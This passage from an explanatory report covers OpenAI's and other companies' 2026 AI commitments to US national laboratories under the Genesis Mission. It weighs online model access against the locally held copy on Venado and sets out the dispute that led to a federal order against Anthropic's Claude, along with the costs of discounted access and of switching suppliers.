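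Early access could also let the laboratories test a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. OpenAI said laboratory leaders could use the time to prepare "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure". It did not promise to delay a release if the laboratories' evaluations found a problem.

By October OpenAI had pledged $200 million to the mission's consortium, nearly 14 times the $14.5 million in July commitments, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). No breakdown of that sum appears to be public, so it may include the July offers. Nvidia pledged $1 billion and AMD $500 million, together more than 60 per cent of the $2.4 billion total. The pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, although Wilkinson described the companies as investing in the programme. OpenAI can therefore meet much of its pledge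 by letting researchers use models it already runs.

In November OpenAI offered 200,000 researchers around the world free access to its frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Science*. That is 100 times the number in the Codex offer. The programme is for academic researchers, so some laboratory employees may not be eligible. But if ordinary access is becoming free for scientists, the special biology and cybersecurity tools would be the hardest part of the July package for the laboratories to get elsewhere.

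### Two campaigns to test the models

OpenAI divided its support between wide access and a few ambitious projects. In July it described two planned campaigns and what each would do.

One is a search for better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Known superconductors must be kept very cold, and some of those that work at higher temperatures also need enormous pressure, which makes them impractical for power lines or most machines. The campaign would combine AI models with simulation and experiments to look for materials that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures.

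An AI model could help by searching the literature, proposing compounds and writing the programs that simulate them, but people would still have to make the materials and measure them. That is the slowest part of the work, and laboratories would need other money for it, because the $3 million pays for API use, not for furnaces or technicians. Success is easy to recognise, because a superconductor's electrical resistance disappears and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. When a South Korean group announced in 2023 that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, other researchers took only a few weeks to show that it was not.

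The other campaign, "An Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", would try to find out which scientific problems AI can already help solve with existing knowledge, data and computing power, and which need new evidence from the physical world. Mathematical proofs are in the first group. In November, OpenAI described how GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea about the equations of particle physics into a detailed proof. The search for superconductors needs at least some new physical evidence.

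A reliable atlas would show the department where to spend money on computing and where on experiments. It would go out of date quickly, as newer models solve problems that older ones could not. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since every problem marked as solvable is a reason to buy more access to its models. The laboratories could deal with this by choosing the problems themselves, trying several companies' models and publishing the failures.

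### How online access differs from the copy on Venado

The July commitments did not extend the arrangement at Los Alamos. The new access is closer to an ordinary customer's, though cheaper and in some cases less restricted:

| | Copy on Venado | Access under the July commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Los Alamos | OpenAI |
| Data that users may enter | Classified data, if they are cleared for it | Unclassified data, within each laboratory's rules |
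| Who pays | Not public | OpenAI for the free parts; researchers pay a quarter of the price for discounted API use |
| How new models arrive | By physical delivery and security approval | Online, as OpenAI releases them, and earlier for some laboratory leaders |
| What happens if the company withdraws | The copy would still run, though the contract might forbid its use | Access ends |

The clearest advantage of the online route is faster access to new models, since nobody has announced a replacement for o3 on Venado, but limits on what data staff can enter reduce that advantage. Unclassified material includes some that a laboratory must still protect, such as a company's trade secrets or export-controlled designs, and staff need approval before putting it into an outside service. Trump's order calls for uniform rules on data and security, but those rules apply to outside partners who use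 the government's systems. They do not automatically allow a laboratory employee to paste protected data into Codex.

A weapons scientist who starts a project online with a recent model may have to start over on Venado, because a method that works with the newer model may not work with the older one there.

### Other suppliers, and the order to stop using Claude

The laboratories had more than one supplier before the Genesis Mission began. The AI Jam used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop reported that in 2025, after a pilot, Anthropic made its Claude chatbot available to the entire staff of Livermore. Livermore has nearly 10,000 employees, so the deal covered about five times as many people as OpenAI's later Codex offer. Livermore, one of the three laboratories that share OpenAI's model on Venado, therefore chose a rival's product for everyday work.

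On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude and wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS, Trump told most agencies to stop immediately and gave the Pentagon six months. The agency that negotiates government-wide purchases ended its agreement with Anthropic the same day. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that staff at both Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory were using Claude.

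The Department of Energy did not immediately say what its laboratories would do. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The result of that review does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether Livermore's staff lost access to Claude, or for how long.

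Users elsewhere have lost access to AI models suddenly. In June, Anthropic suspended its two best models for all customers after the government put export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to one of those models because of the earlier supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

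The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate legal rules, and the courts then reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That decision allows the Pentagon to bar Claude from its own work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

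The ruling concerns the Pentagon, not the Department of Energy, but laboratories work for both. The Pentagon's part of the Genesis Mission includes a biosecurity project with Livermore. Livermore's scientists might therefore have to avoid Claude on that project even if the Department of Energy lets them use it on others.

While one department barred Anthropic as a supplier, the company regained favour elsewhere in the government. On 8 October, two weeks after the appeals court's decision, it pledged $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission. By the end of the month it had a new purchasing agreement that gives government customers a 40 per cent discount, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*.

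### The case for cheap access, and what it could cost later

Discounted access gets new models to scientists quickly, because a laboratory does not need to buy chips, install anything or wait for a delivery, and people at many sites can start at once. It also lets a team find out cheaply whether a model is useful. A team that spends $5,000 and learns that a model keeps getting physics wrong has lost much less than one that signed a long contract.

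The offers also benefit the companies commercially. Axios noted that the large AI companies sold their services cheaply to the government in 2025, "hoping for wide uptake across agencies". Scientists who learn to work with one company's tools are likely to ask for them again, and the department will have to decide what to pay once the discounts end.

Suppose a team uses $100,000 of API access a year and pays $25,000 for it. Without the discount, it would have to find another $75,000 or cut its use by three quarters. The increase may be smaller, because the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall. If the same work costs half as much when the discount ends, the team would pay $50,000, still twice its old bill. But newer models often reason at greater length, and agents make many requests for each task, so use may grow faster than prices fall.

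The difficulty of switching suppliers depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise papers can switch to a rival in an afternoon. A team that has built agents around one model has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and perhaps get new security approval. If the agents run simulations for a safety assessment, the team would also have to show that the results are still reliable.

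The Department of Energy as a whole does not depend on OpenAI, since it has agreements with most of the company's main rivals. Individual projects are more likely to depend on one supplier, because they may use only one model. A second supplier helps a project only if its staff have already tested that supplier's model and have permission to use it. A laboratory with a test like the fusion questions that Los Alamos and Nvidia put to 22 models can check a replacement in days.

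The Anthropic dispute also suggests that the main risk may not come from the supplier. The president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, although the company had not raised its prices or abandoned the laboratories. Having the weights would not have protected a laboratory, because the ban covered the technology wherever it ran. If a future president quarrelled with OpenAI, Los Alamos might have to switch off o3 even though the copy is on its own computer.

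Holding the weights protects a laboratory against changes the company makes. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the appeals court's majority opinion that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing certain national security work.

Open models, whose weights anybody can download, offer the same protection without a special agreement. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the department launched in August 2026. Laboratories could run these models on their own machines for as long as they liked, including on classified networks. They would still pay for the chips, electricity and staff, which OpenAI includes in its price.
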